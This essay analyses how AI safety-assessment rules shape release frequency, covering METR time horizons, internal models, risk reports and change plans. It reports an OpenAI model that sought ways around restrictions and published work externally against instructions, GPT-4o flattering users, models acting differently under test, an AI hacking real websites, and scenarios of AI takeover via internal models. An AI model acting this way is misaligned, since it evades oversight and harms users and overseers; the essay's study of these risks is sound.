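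If companies released fewer models, the outside evaluator METR could test a larger share of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every notable model. In mid-2026, METR still hadn't published a result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both flagship models released that April.

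### Time for society to adapt

When releases come quarterly, schools, employers and security teams have slightly more time overall to prepare for a given level of AI, because the average improvement reaches them a month later. But they lose some of the warning. A security team that sees a new kind of attack while it still usually fails can prepare for the version that works, and a larger release may skip that early stage.

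One company's batching matters less if its rivals are close behind. Suppose three equally capable companies each release every three months, on staggered dates. The public then gets a new leading model every month, each about a month's progress ahead of the last. Society would adapt roughly as gradually as if a single company released monthly. This stops working if one company is far ahead, or if all three launch together, perhaps to beat a legal deadline.

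A developer learns less from the use of rivals' models than from the use of its own. OpenAI, for example, can read about problems with Claude, but it can't examine the conversations in which they occurred, and its own models may not have the same faults.

### Judging the next model by the last one

Among the benefits of gradual deployment, the ability to infer the next model's safety from the current one's depends most on how much changes between releases. OpenAI based this inference on progress being continuous. Nolan reported a stricter condition from Robert Trager, that releases should be very frequent and the changes between them minor. Fewer, larger releases move a developer further from meeting both requirements.

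Even frequent releases may not be enough for safety. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that gradual deployment, with proper precautions, was the right strategy for the time being, but objected to the assumption that AI has no abrupt phase changes. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, among others, were plausibly such changes. He worried most about future ones, when safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

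OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2026. Its earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they ran into a restriction. A new model built to work for very long periods often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. Experience with the earlier models hadn't prepared OpenAI for this behavior, and neither had its tests, as OpenAI acknowledged that July.

Smaller steps would have helped only if an intermediate model had occasionally shown the same persistence. Frequent releases give early warning of a behaviour that grows gradually from version to version, but not of one that appears suddenly. Even then, the developer has fewer possible causes to check after a small step.

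### How much changes in one, three or six months

METR's time-horizon measure gives a rough idea of how much AI capability grows between releases. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

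In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer's progress keeps to that pace, waiting *t* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6). The last column uses a doubling time of seven months for comparison. One of the researchers who developed the measure put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months in a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026).

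| Time between releases | Step if horizons double every 3.6 months | Step if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

AI now advances about as much in three months as it did in six on the older trend. A developer that has always released twice a year is therefore taking much larger steps with each release than it used to, and would have to release about twice as often to keep them the same size.

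The estimate of the doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. An error of that size would put the six-month step between 2.9 and 3.6 times. Estimates for single models are much less reliable. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, but measurement noise could still easily hide a one-month step of 1.2 times.

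Time horizon does not measure risk. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. The measure also leaves out how a model tends to behave, so an update could make a model start flattering its users without changing its time horizon. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because each remaining failure may take more human labour to fix.

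Steps may also be smaller in practical work than the table suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

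### When harm grows faster than the step

Whether fewer, larger releases cause more total harm depends on how harm grows with release size. Suppose a release of size *s* causes harm *s*ᵖ, and a developer covers a total distance *D* in *n* equal releases. Each release has size *D*/*n*, so the total harm is *n*(*D*/*n*)ᵖ.

A distance of 12 can be covered by twelve releases of size 1 or four of size 3. If *p* = 1, either schedule causes 12 units of harm. If *p* = 2, the twelve small releases still cause 12 units, but the four large ones cause 9 each, or 36 in total.

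Suppose the developer made four releases instead of twelve because a rule required a full assessment of each. The last column shows how much of the harm the assessments must prevent for those four releases to do as well as twelve unassessed ones.

| *p* | Harm from 12 releases | Harm from 4 releases | Share that four assessments must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6.9 | None |
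| 1 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 1.5 | 12 | 20.8 | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 67% |
| 3 | 12 | 108 | 89% |

With *p* = 2, assessments that prevented two thirds of the harm would only return total harm to its original level. If they prevented 80%, the total would fall to 7.2, so the rule would help despite the batching. But if the developer kept making twelve releases and assessed each one equally well, the total would be 2.4, so batching would halve the benefit of assessment.

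Comparing the rule with twelve unassessed releases favors the rule, because developers normally do some testing. If light checks would have prevented half the harm from the small releases, the four full assessments would need to prevent five sixths of the harm from the large ones to do as well.

The value of *p* probably differs between harms. If each change has an independent chance of being faulty, as with many software bugs, *p* is about 1 and grouping changes doesn't affect the total harm. If changes interact, or if a large step overwhelms the people who have to respond to it, *p* is higher. Fewer releases do reduce some costs. A company that builds on someone else's model may have to retest its product after every release, however small, so twelve releases would require more retesting than four.

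There seems to be no estimate of *p* for AI releases, and one would be hard to get even with good data on harm, because there is no agreed unit for the size of a step. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that existing measures can rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another. Measured in hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was larger than all the progress before it, which few people would accept as accurate. Counting in doublings has problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

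Whether batching releases increases total harm can depend on the unit used to measure each step. If harm is proportional to the hours that a release adds to the time horizon, batching doesn't change the total. If harm grows with the square of the number of doublings, combining three equal steps into one triples the total. The same models and dates fit both descriptions. The exponent is useful for stating a belief about large steps, but an argument that relies on a particular value needs a reason for it.

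### The case for fewer, more careful releases

Withdrawing a model can't undo some harms, such as a weapon it has already helped someone build. Developers who rely on learning from use would discover harms like that only after a disaster. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which he said no other industry would be allowed to do. If the important evidence has to come from tests before release, four thorough assessments may well protect people better than twelve hurried ones.

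Mowshowitz argues that a company can release far more aggressively and still be responsible if it keeps the model on its own computers, because it has better options when something goes wrong. The case for careful checks before release is strongest for models that people can download.

Small steps offer some protection even against permanent harm. Suppose models become dangerous at some level of capability, but nobody knows exactly which. The first public model past that level will exceed it by half a step on average, which is 0.5 units for steps of size 1 and 1.5 units for steps of size 3. A model that is barely dangerous will presumably help fewer people cause harm, and failed attempts may alert the developer. But the developer has to notice them and stop before the next release, which could be a month away. Mowshowitz accepts gradual deployment only if companies use it partly to work out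 when to stop.

A required assessment also forces someone to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests gave the company a reason not to release it. A stream of minor updates may never force such a decision, because no single update seems important enough to delay. Frequent releases can also become a habit, and Mowshowitz notes that normalizing the release of models as soon as they are ready affects other companies' decisions too.

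Many small steps can add up to a large change that nobody examined. If the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 each month, it grows by a factor of about nine in a year, yet each step might be too small to measure reliably. A reviewer who compares each model only with the one before it could approve all twelve steps without seeing anything unusual, as happens with bio-creep in medical devices.

Comparing every release with a fixed earlier model, as the EU Code's lighter route does, would remedy this last problem without requiring large steps between releases. The arguments from permanent harm and from forced decisions are harder to answer. They are most persuasive for dangers that laboratory tests can detect, such as help with weapons. A longer wait before release would have helped much less with a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's tests missed and users found in a weekend.

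### Models that only the developer's staff can use

A developer that holds a model back from the public usually keeps using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that this internal use can make delays harmful. It recommends not delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

The argument concerns two dangers, a takeover by an AI with goals that no human shares and a takeover on behalf of a small group of people. The essay describes a cycle that could lead to either. A company first uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it is both able and inclined to. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to help build the next model.

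The catastrophe in this account comes after a public release, but the author thinks a check at that point would be too late, because the internal model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. A check at release also misses the period when staff rely on the model most heavily. One reader suggested that a takeover was much more likely to start from an internal model.

The author thinks delay has other drawbacks. If the public sees only older models, AI may advance faster than society can understand it or respond. Only a few people can use the strongest abilities, and outside researchers can't study the newest models or use them for safety work.

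Some evidence supports the worry about public understanding. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

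Giving evaluators access to internal models only partly makes up for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, the public could read METR's conclusions but could not check much of the evidence behind them.

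The essay concedes that delay probably reduces the danger of people using AI for biological or cyber attacks in the short term. It finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful beyond that, because society will have had less practice. It also concedes that the best defence against misuse may be to keep public models permanently behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. That would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If public models later caught up in one jump, society might be less prepared than if they had improved steadily.

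The author calls speeding up rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its answers. That brings powerful AI closer and reduces the leading company's head start, which it might otherwise have used to work on safety. Blocking the use of a model for advanced AI research could reduce the problem, and Anthropic has begun trying this. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside.

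Another objection is political. Delaying public releases might be a first step towards slowing development itself, which could make the delay worthwhile even if its direct effects were bad.

The essay expresses doubt that anyone could keep an AI capable of taking over from the public until it was safe. Such an AI might behave well in tests because it was being tested, or influence the decision about its own release. Competition would push the company to release something so useful, and someone might steal the model and release it.

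The essay lists the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 among the policies that have widened the internal–public gap or could widen it. How much they widen it depends on whether they delay releases or lead developers to batch improvements into fewer, larger ones. Suppose a developer's staff use every improvement immediately. If the developer releases monthly but each release first spends three months in review, the public is always three to four months behind the staff, but each release still adds only one month of improvements. If reviews take no time but the developer releases quarterly, the public is zero to three months behind, and each release adds three months of improvements.

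Batching releases to save on assessment costs probably contributes much less to the gap than long reviews or safety decisions. In the order-quantity model's starting case, an improvement waited half a month on average to be released. Quadrupling the assessment cost raised the wait only to a month, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 in time horizon. The 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 were equivalent to almost a doubling of time horizon.

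The essay is therefore a better argument against long delays before public release than against assessing each release. It also supports assessing models earlier, before staff start using them for research. The essay favors releasing a model publicly before the company uses it to automate its own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. Few companies would like that order, because rivals would get the model at the same time as the company's own researchers.

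### What developers can learn without a public release

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes how the company learned from a model that the public couldn't use, the one that kept trying when it met restrictions. OpenAI gave some staff limited access and monitored what the model did. It paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole course of a task rather than each action separately. Actions that seem acceptable separately can together lead to something that nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

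OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI also found that when the model did better on tests based on real incidents, it behaved more safely in later use. This is good evidence that developers learn things from a model's use that they don't learn from tests, and that this doesn't always require a public release.

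This evidence is limited because OpenAI wrote the account itself, the replay was small, and several weeks is a short time. Internal use also wasn't completely contained. In one incident, the model published some of its work outside the company despite an instruction to share it only internally, and outsiders had started using the work before OpenAI took it down. The incident did little damage, but a similar failure in a more dangerous model could cause harm before the model is released.

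Staff also can't produce the range of situations that the public does. Suppose a fault occurs once in every million conversations. If 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day, they will see it about once every 50 days. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had one conversation a week, the fault would appear 500 times in the first week. Employees also differ from the public in that they know how the model works, mostly aren't trying to misuse it, and few will turn to it in a personal crisis while someone monitors the results.

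Internal use can still make up for part of what batching loses. A developer that releases quarterly can give its staff each month's changes as soon as they are ready, so they try twelve versions a year while the public gets four. If a fault appears, the developer only has to search one month's changes instead of three months' worth. It also sees how behaviour develops between public releases, which brings it closer to Trager's condition of frequent, minor changes.

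Giving selected outsiders early access to a model adds testers with different skills and purposes. Nolan noted that OpenAI's 2025 post on safety didn't mention this kind of staged deployment, although the company had used it for GPT-2. Outside security experts can look for misuse that employees wouldn't think of and begin preparing defences. But *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that limited access has fairly little value, because only a full release shows what a model can really do and makes society at large aware of it. Staff and selected testers can't adapt on the public's behalf, so most people still get a quarter's worth of changes on the same day.

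## Ways to assess AI models without a full review for each release

Fixed assessment costs encourage developers to batch changes into fewer releases only if each release triggers an assessment. A regulator could instead assess on a set schedule, assess the company rather than its models, or approve some changes in advance. It could also keep a check before every release but make it cheaper.

Each design raises the same three questions: what one more release would cost the developer, which dangers could slip through, and whether the assessment covers models that only staff use. An assessment triggered by a release doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps to itself. This gap became more pressing on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models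 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

| Design | Cost of one more release | What could slip through | Models used only by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every few months | Very low | A dangerous model released between reports | Covered, if the rules include them |
| Assessment of the company | Very low | A bad model from a well-run company | Covered |
| Changes approved in advance | The agreed tests | Side effects that nobody thought to test for | Usually not covered |
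| Cheaper assessment of each release | Lower than now | Mistakes carried over from earlier assessments | Not covered |

### Reports at fixed intervals

Tying assessments to releases has drawbacks besides batching. Companies are usually in a rush to launch, so if a launch has to wait for a safety report, staff will finish the report on time even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may drop more useful work to meet the deadline. The timing also implies that the danger starts at release, but by then staff may have used the model for months, and someone could have stolen it.

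One alternative is a report every three months on whatever models the developer has at the time. The developer then does much the same work whether it released one model that quarter or four, so it has little reason to batch releases. Another option is a report within a month of each release. That removes the rush before launch, but the developer still has to write a report for each one.

Assessing models before staff start using them would catch some dangers earlier. But it would add to the time pressure, and companies would resist describing products they hadn't announced. Under a milder rule, a quarterly report would have to cover an internal model only if it is clearly more capable than the company's public models and staff have used it for some time.

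A quarterly report can't prevent a dangerous model from being released the next day. The approach assumes that evidence about earlier models is a good guide to later ones, so its supporters want a safety buffer, with safeguards strong enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, the safeguards have to be ready for a model with about 3.2 times the current time horizon. If progress sped up much more, a six-month buffer would become unrealistic and companies would have to report more often.

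One drawback of periodic reports is that they don't have to be finished before a model is released. Pre-release testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under a purely quarterly system, the report might have described the model's faults only after the public had it. Periodic reports therefore work better alongside some check at release than as a replacement for it.

California already has a limited form of periodic reporting. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Large developers send the state these reports, which summarize risks from the company's internal use of its models.

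### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic combines scheduled risk reports with checks at release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report includes every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Internal models that do large-scale research with full autonomy are always included.

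Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model, but the risk report doesn't have to be ready for the launch. Between reports, two events require an extra analysis of a single model, which the policy calls an off-cycle update:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of the same two kinds, than every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

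A small improvement triggers neither. But Anthropic compares each new model with those it has already analysed, so a series of small improvements will eventually require another analysis. The EU Code's lighter route has a similar safeguard. However, Anthropic decides for itself what "significantly" means, and the 30 days start only once it has made that judgment about an internal model.

Without the off-cycle updates, a model could have waited almost seven months for its first risk report. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August, so a model released on 16 July might not have been covered until the following 14 February. On METR's trend, time horizons grow about 3.8-fold in seven months.

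Shorter intervals between evaluations aren't always better. The first version of the policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy updates that the delay improved the evaluations, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A fixed schedule can therefore rush evaluators just as a launch can, although finishing an evaluation three days late harms a company much less than delaying a launch by three days.

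The first two reports show what this system catches and misses. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. By then the report was also out of date. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes in a footnote that the argument didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February. Anthropic covered some of Mythos Preview's risks in a separate report on that model.

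The August report did better on internal models. It disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release but staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. An assessment triggered only by releases would not have covered Model 2, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought was probably the best model in the world. He had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because this one disclosed so much that Anthropic could have kept quiet, though he considered the month since its coverage date "quite a while" at the current pace.

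The same report disclosed a fault that had little to do with any particular release. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. The fault remained through the launches of at least four new top models and the February risk report, so reviewing the whole company every few months doesn't guarantee that such faults will be found quickly.

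Outside review adds another delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date, which was long enough for time horizons to double. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The warning was still useful in November, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic used the models over the summer.

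The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for a review. Anthropic may keep reviews private if the Trust requested them. Writing about version 3.0, Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models but objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. A law could keep the schedule and take some of those decisions away from the company.

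### Assessing the company

Periodic reports still consist mostly of arguments about particular models. In a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further with "entity-based regulation," which would cover companies based on characteristics such as very high annual spending on AI research and development. Rules for models usually use training compute to determine which models they cover, but training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Some risks, such as weak security or careless internal use, also aren't specific to any one model. A spending threshold would exempt small firms too.

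Once a company is over such a threshold, one more release adds almost nothing to its regulatory costs. The supervisor looks at how the company tests models, protects them from theft, decides what to release and responds to incidents. UN Regulation 156 takes a similar approach to carmakers' software update systems, although a change to an approved system, such as the brakes, can still need its own approval.

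The obvious weakness of assessing a company's process instead of each release is that a well-run company can still release a bad model. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's testing process, which had no test for flattery. A supervisor who reviewed that process beforehand might have noticed the gap, but might just as easily have approved the process.

FDA tried company-level assessment of medical software in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. FDA would assess how a company designed, tested and monitored its software. A company that did well could launch lower-risk products with a shorter review or none, and would report on how those products performed in use.

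FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly because it concluded that it couldn't put the approach into practice without new legislation. Its existing powers are built around reviewing devices, and working within them had also left it with few suitable products to try the method on. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether good companies reliably make safe software, but better evidence that a regulator can't replace product reviews with company reviews when the law requires product reviews. In the same year, Congress gave legal backing to the narrower idea of change plans.

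METR has tried a voluntary company-level assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of releases, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, but a legal requirement would presumably remove that option.

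Evaluators can also work inside the company continuously. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own staff have. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or has commercial value. It therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

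Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Earlier terms did allow a veto. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report that Anthropic gave them, and Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't ask for any redactions. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

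OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in a post titled "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It covers four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could considerably reduce the work of assessing an extra release. They already know the company's systems, so the developer doesn't have to find and brief a new team each time, and they can study a model while it is still in training. They also see models that are never released. But a team of six has limited time. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days, and if each had needed the team's full attention, releases would have had to wait for the evaluators. A team that spends years in a company's offices may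 also grow less willing to criticise it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

### Approving changes in advance

A change plan like the ones the FDA authorises for medical devices would let the developer of a general-purpose model release an improvement to its spreadsheet skills as soon as it passed the agreed tests, without a new full assessment.

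To be worth much, such a plan would have to specify at least:

- the permitted changes, such as further training on spreadsheet tasks up to a stated amount of computing power, with no new tools and no wider access;
- the reference model, which should be the last fully assessed version, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed;
- the tests for every new version, including tests of things the change isn't meant to affect, such as flattery and willingness to help with weapons;
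- the result on each test that would put a change outside the plan;
- the rollout, meaning how many users get the new version first, what the developer monitors, and how quickly it can restore the old one;
- an expiry date, or a total gain in capability after which the developer needs a new full assessment.

The tests are fairly easy to write for ContaCT, the software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It does one job, and sensitivity and specificity describe most of how well it does it. If retraining makes it worse, one of those numbers will probably fall. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and training it on one can change how it does the others, so its developer has to decide in advance which side effects to look for.

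Adding more tests makes a sound update more likely to fail by chance. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of failing a sound update, and the results are independent. With two tests, a sound update fails at least one of them about 2% of the time. With 200 tests, it does so 87% of the time. The developer can set looser limits, but then more real faults will pass. It can rerun failed tests, but with unlimited retries the tests would block few updates.

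Rare faults are hard to catch. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. A full assessment has the same problem, but a person doing one can look further if they notice something odd. A plan, by contrast, commits everyone to a decision before they have seen the model.

A plan would probably not have caught OpenAI's flattery problem either. If OpenAI had written one in early 2025, it would presumably have listed the tests it was already using, which missed the problem. The expert testers' doubts would have counted for even less, because the update would have met every agreed condition.

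Plans look more promising for changes that restrict a model or restore an earlier state. Examples are tightening a filter, removing a tool or going back to the previous version. RDW's treatment of Tesla's lower speed cap is a good precedent, since the Dutch authority could see that the change wouldn't harm the way the car drove. OpenAI's emergency system-prompt fix for GPT-4o might also fit, if the plan set out what such changes could do. These fixes earn little money, so a fixed cost is especially likely to delay them. (They can have side effects too. A stricter filter might block a doctor's legitimate question.)

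Anthropic has tried something close to advance approval for the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions taken by the model itself. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little of this risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the conclusion would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Less than a month after that review, Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 and promised a new sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Conclusions about future models may hold for small changes, but they probably won't last through several generations.

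It is also uncertain how many AI developers would want a change plan. Few makers of AI medical devices have obtained one, even though they can predict their next update far better than an AI developer can. A developer might spend months agreeing on a plan and then want to make a change it doesn't cover.

### Making each assessment cheaper

A developer that can reuse most of its last assessment doesn't need a new schedule or a plan. A footnote in the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need its own. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together in its risk reports.

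Anthropic already reuses some work between releases. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and referred readers to the August risk report for why it now rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment as low rather than very low. If reuse cut the cost of an assessment from $2 million to $500,000, the best interval between releases in the order-quantity model's starting case would fall from a month to about two weeks, and the step size would halve.

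Reusing an earlier assessment also carries its mistakes into later ones. Anthropic rated that risk as very low in February, then raised its estimate in August after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Any assessment that relied on the February rating would have needed the same correction. Some reused evidence is also weaker than a test of the new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from Anthropic's experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. But it lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

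Automation could cut costs further. Supporters of automated compliance argue that AI rules become cheaper to follow as AI improves, because better models can run tests, read the results, draft reports and check them against several laws at once. If they are right, a rule that is too expensive to follow today might be reasonable in two years.

After Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. A person spending one minute on each of the 133 million exchanges would have needed more than 1,000 working years. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. That left 62, which people could read in a day or two.

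Cheaper assessments may not shrink the steps between releases if progress also speeds up. In the order-quantity model, the step size depends on the assessment cost multiplied by the rate of progress. If AI halves the cost and doubles the rate, developers release twice as often and each step stays the same size. The steps shrink only if the cost falls by a larger factor than the rate of progress rises.

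Some costs, however, are rising. Evaluators need harder tasks to test more capable models, and they often pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison. If time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people) double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. The same number of comparison tasks would then take people, for example, 10,000 hours instead of 1,000. To keep the cost level, AI would have to do nine tenths of that work, but the comparison requires people to do it.

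The results are getting harder to interpret too. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When METR reviewed the February risk report, it questioned the use of staff surveys as evidence, because people's answers to similar surveys had proved unreliable. Judgements on which experts disagree are much harder to automate than tests with a clear pass mark.

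Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that it may be more common than Anthropic believes. Making a test a thousand times cheaper to run doesn't help if the model can detect that it is a test.

The August report includes Claude's review of its misalignment section. Mowshowitz notes that the review included one of the concerns he had raised himself, which suggests that AI reviews can be useful. But a model that was hiding something would be an unreliable judge of a report on whether similar models were hiding things. Anthropic's policy addresses this risk by recommending that, once AI can automate most research, developers carefully examine whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

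Monitoring also has to be running and cover the right activity. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.
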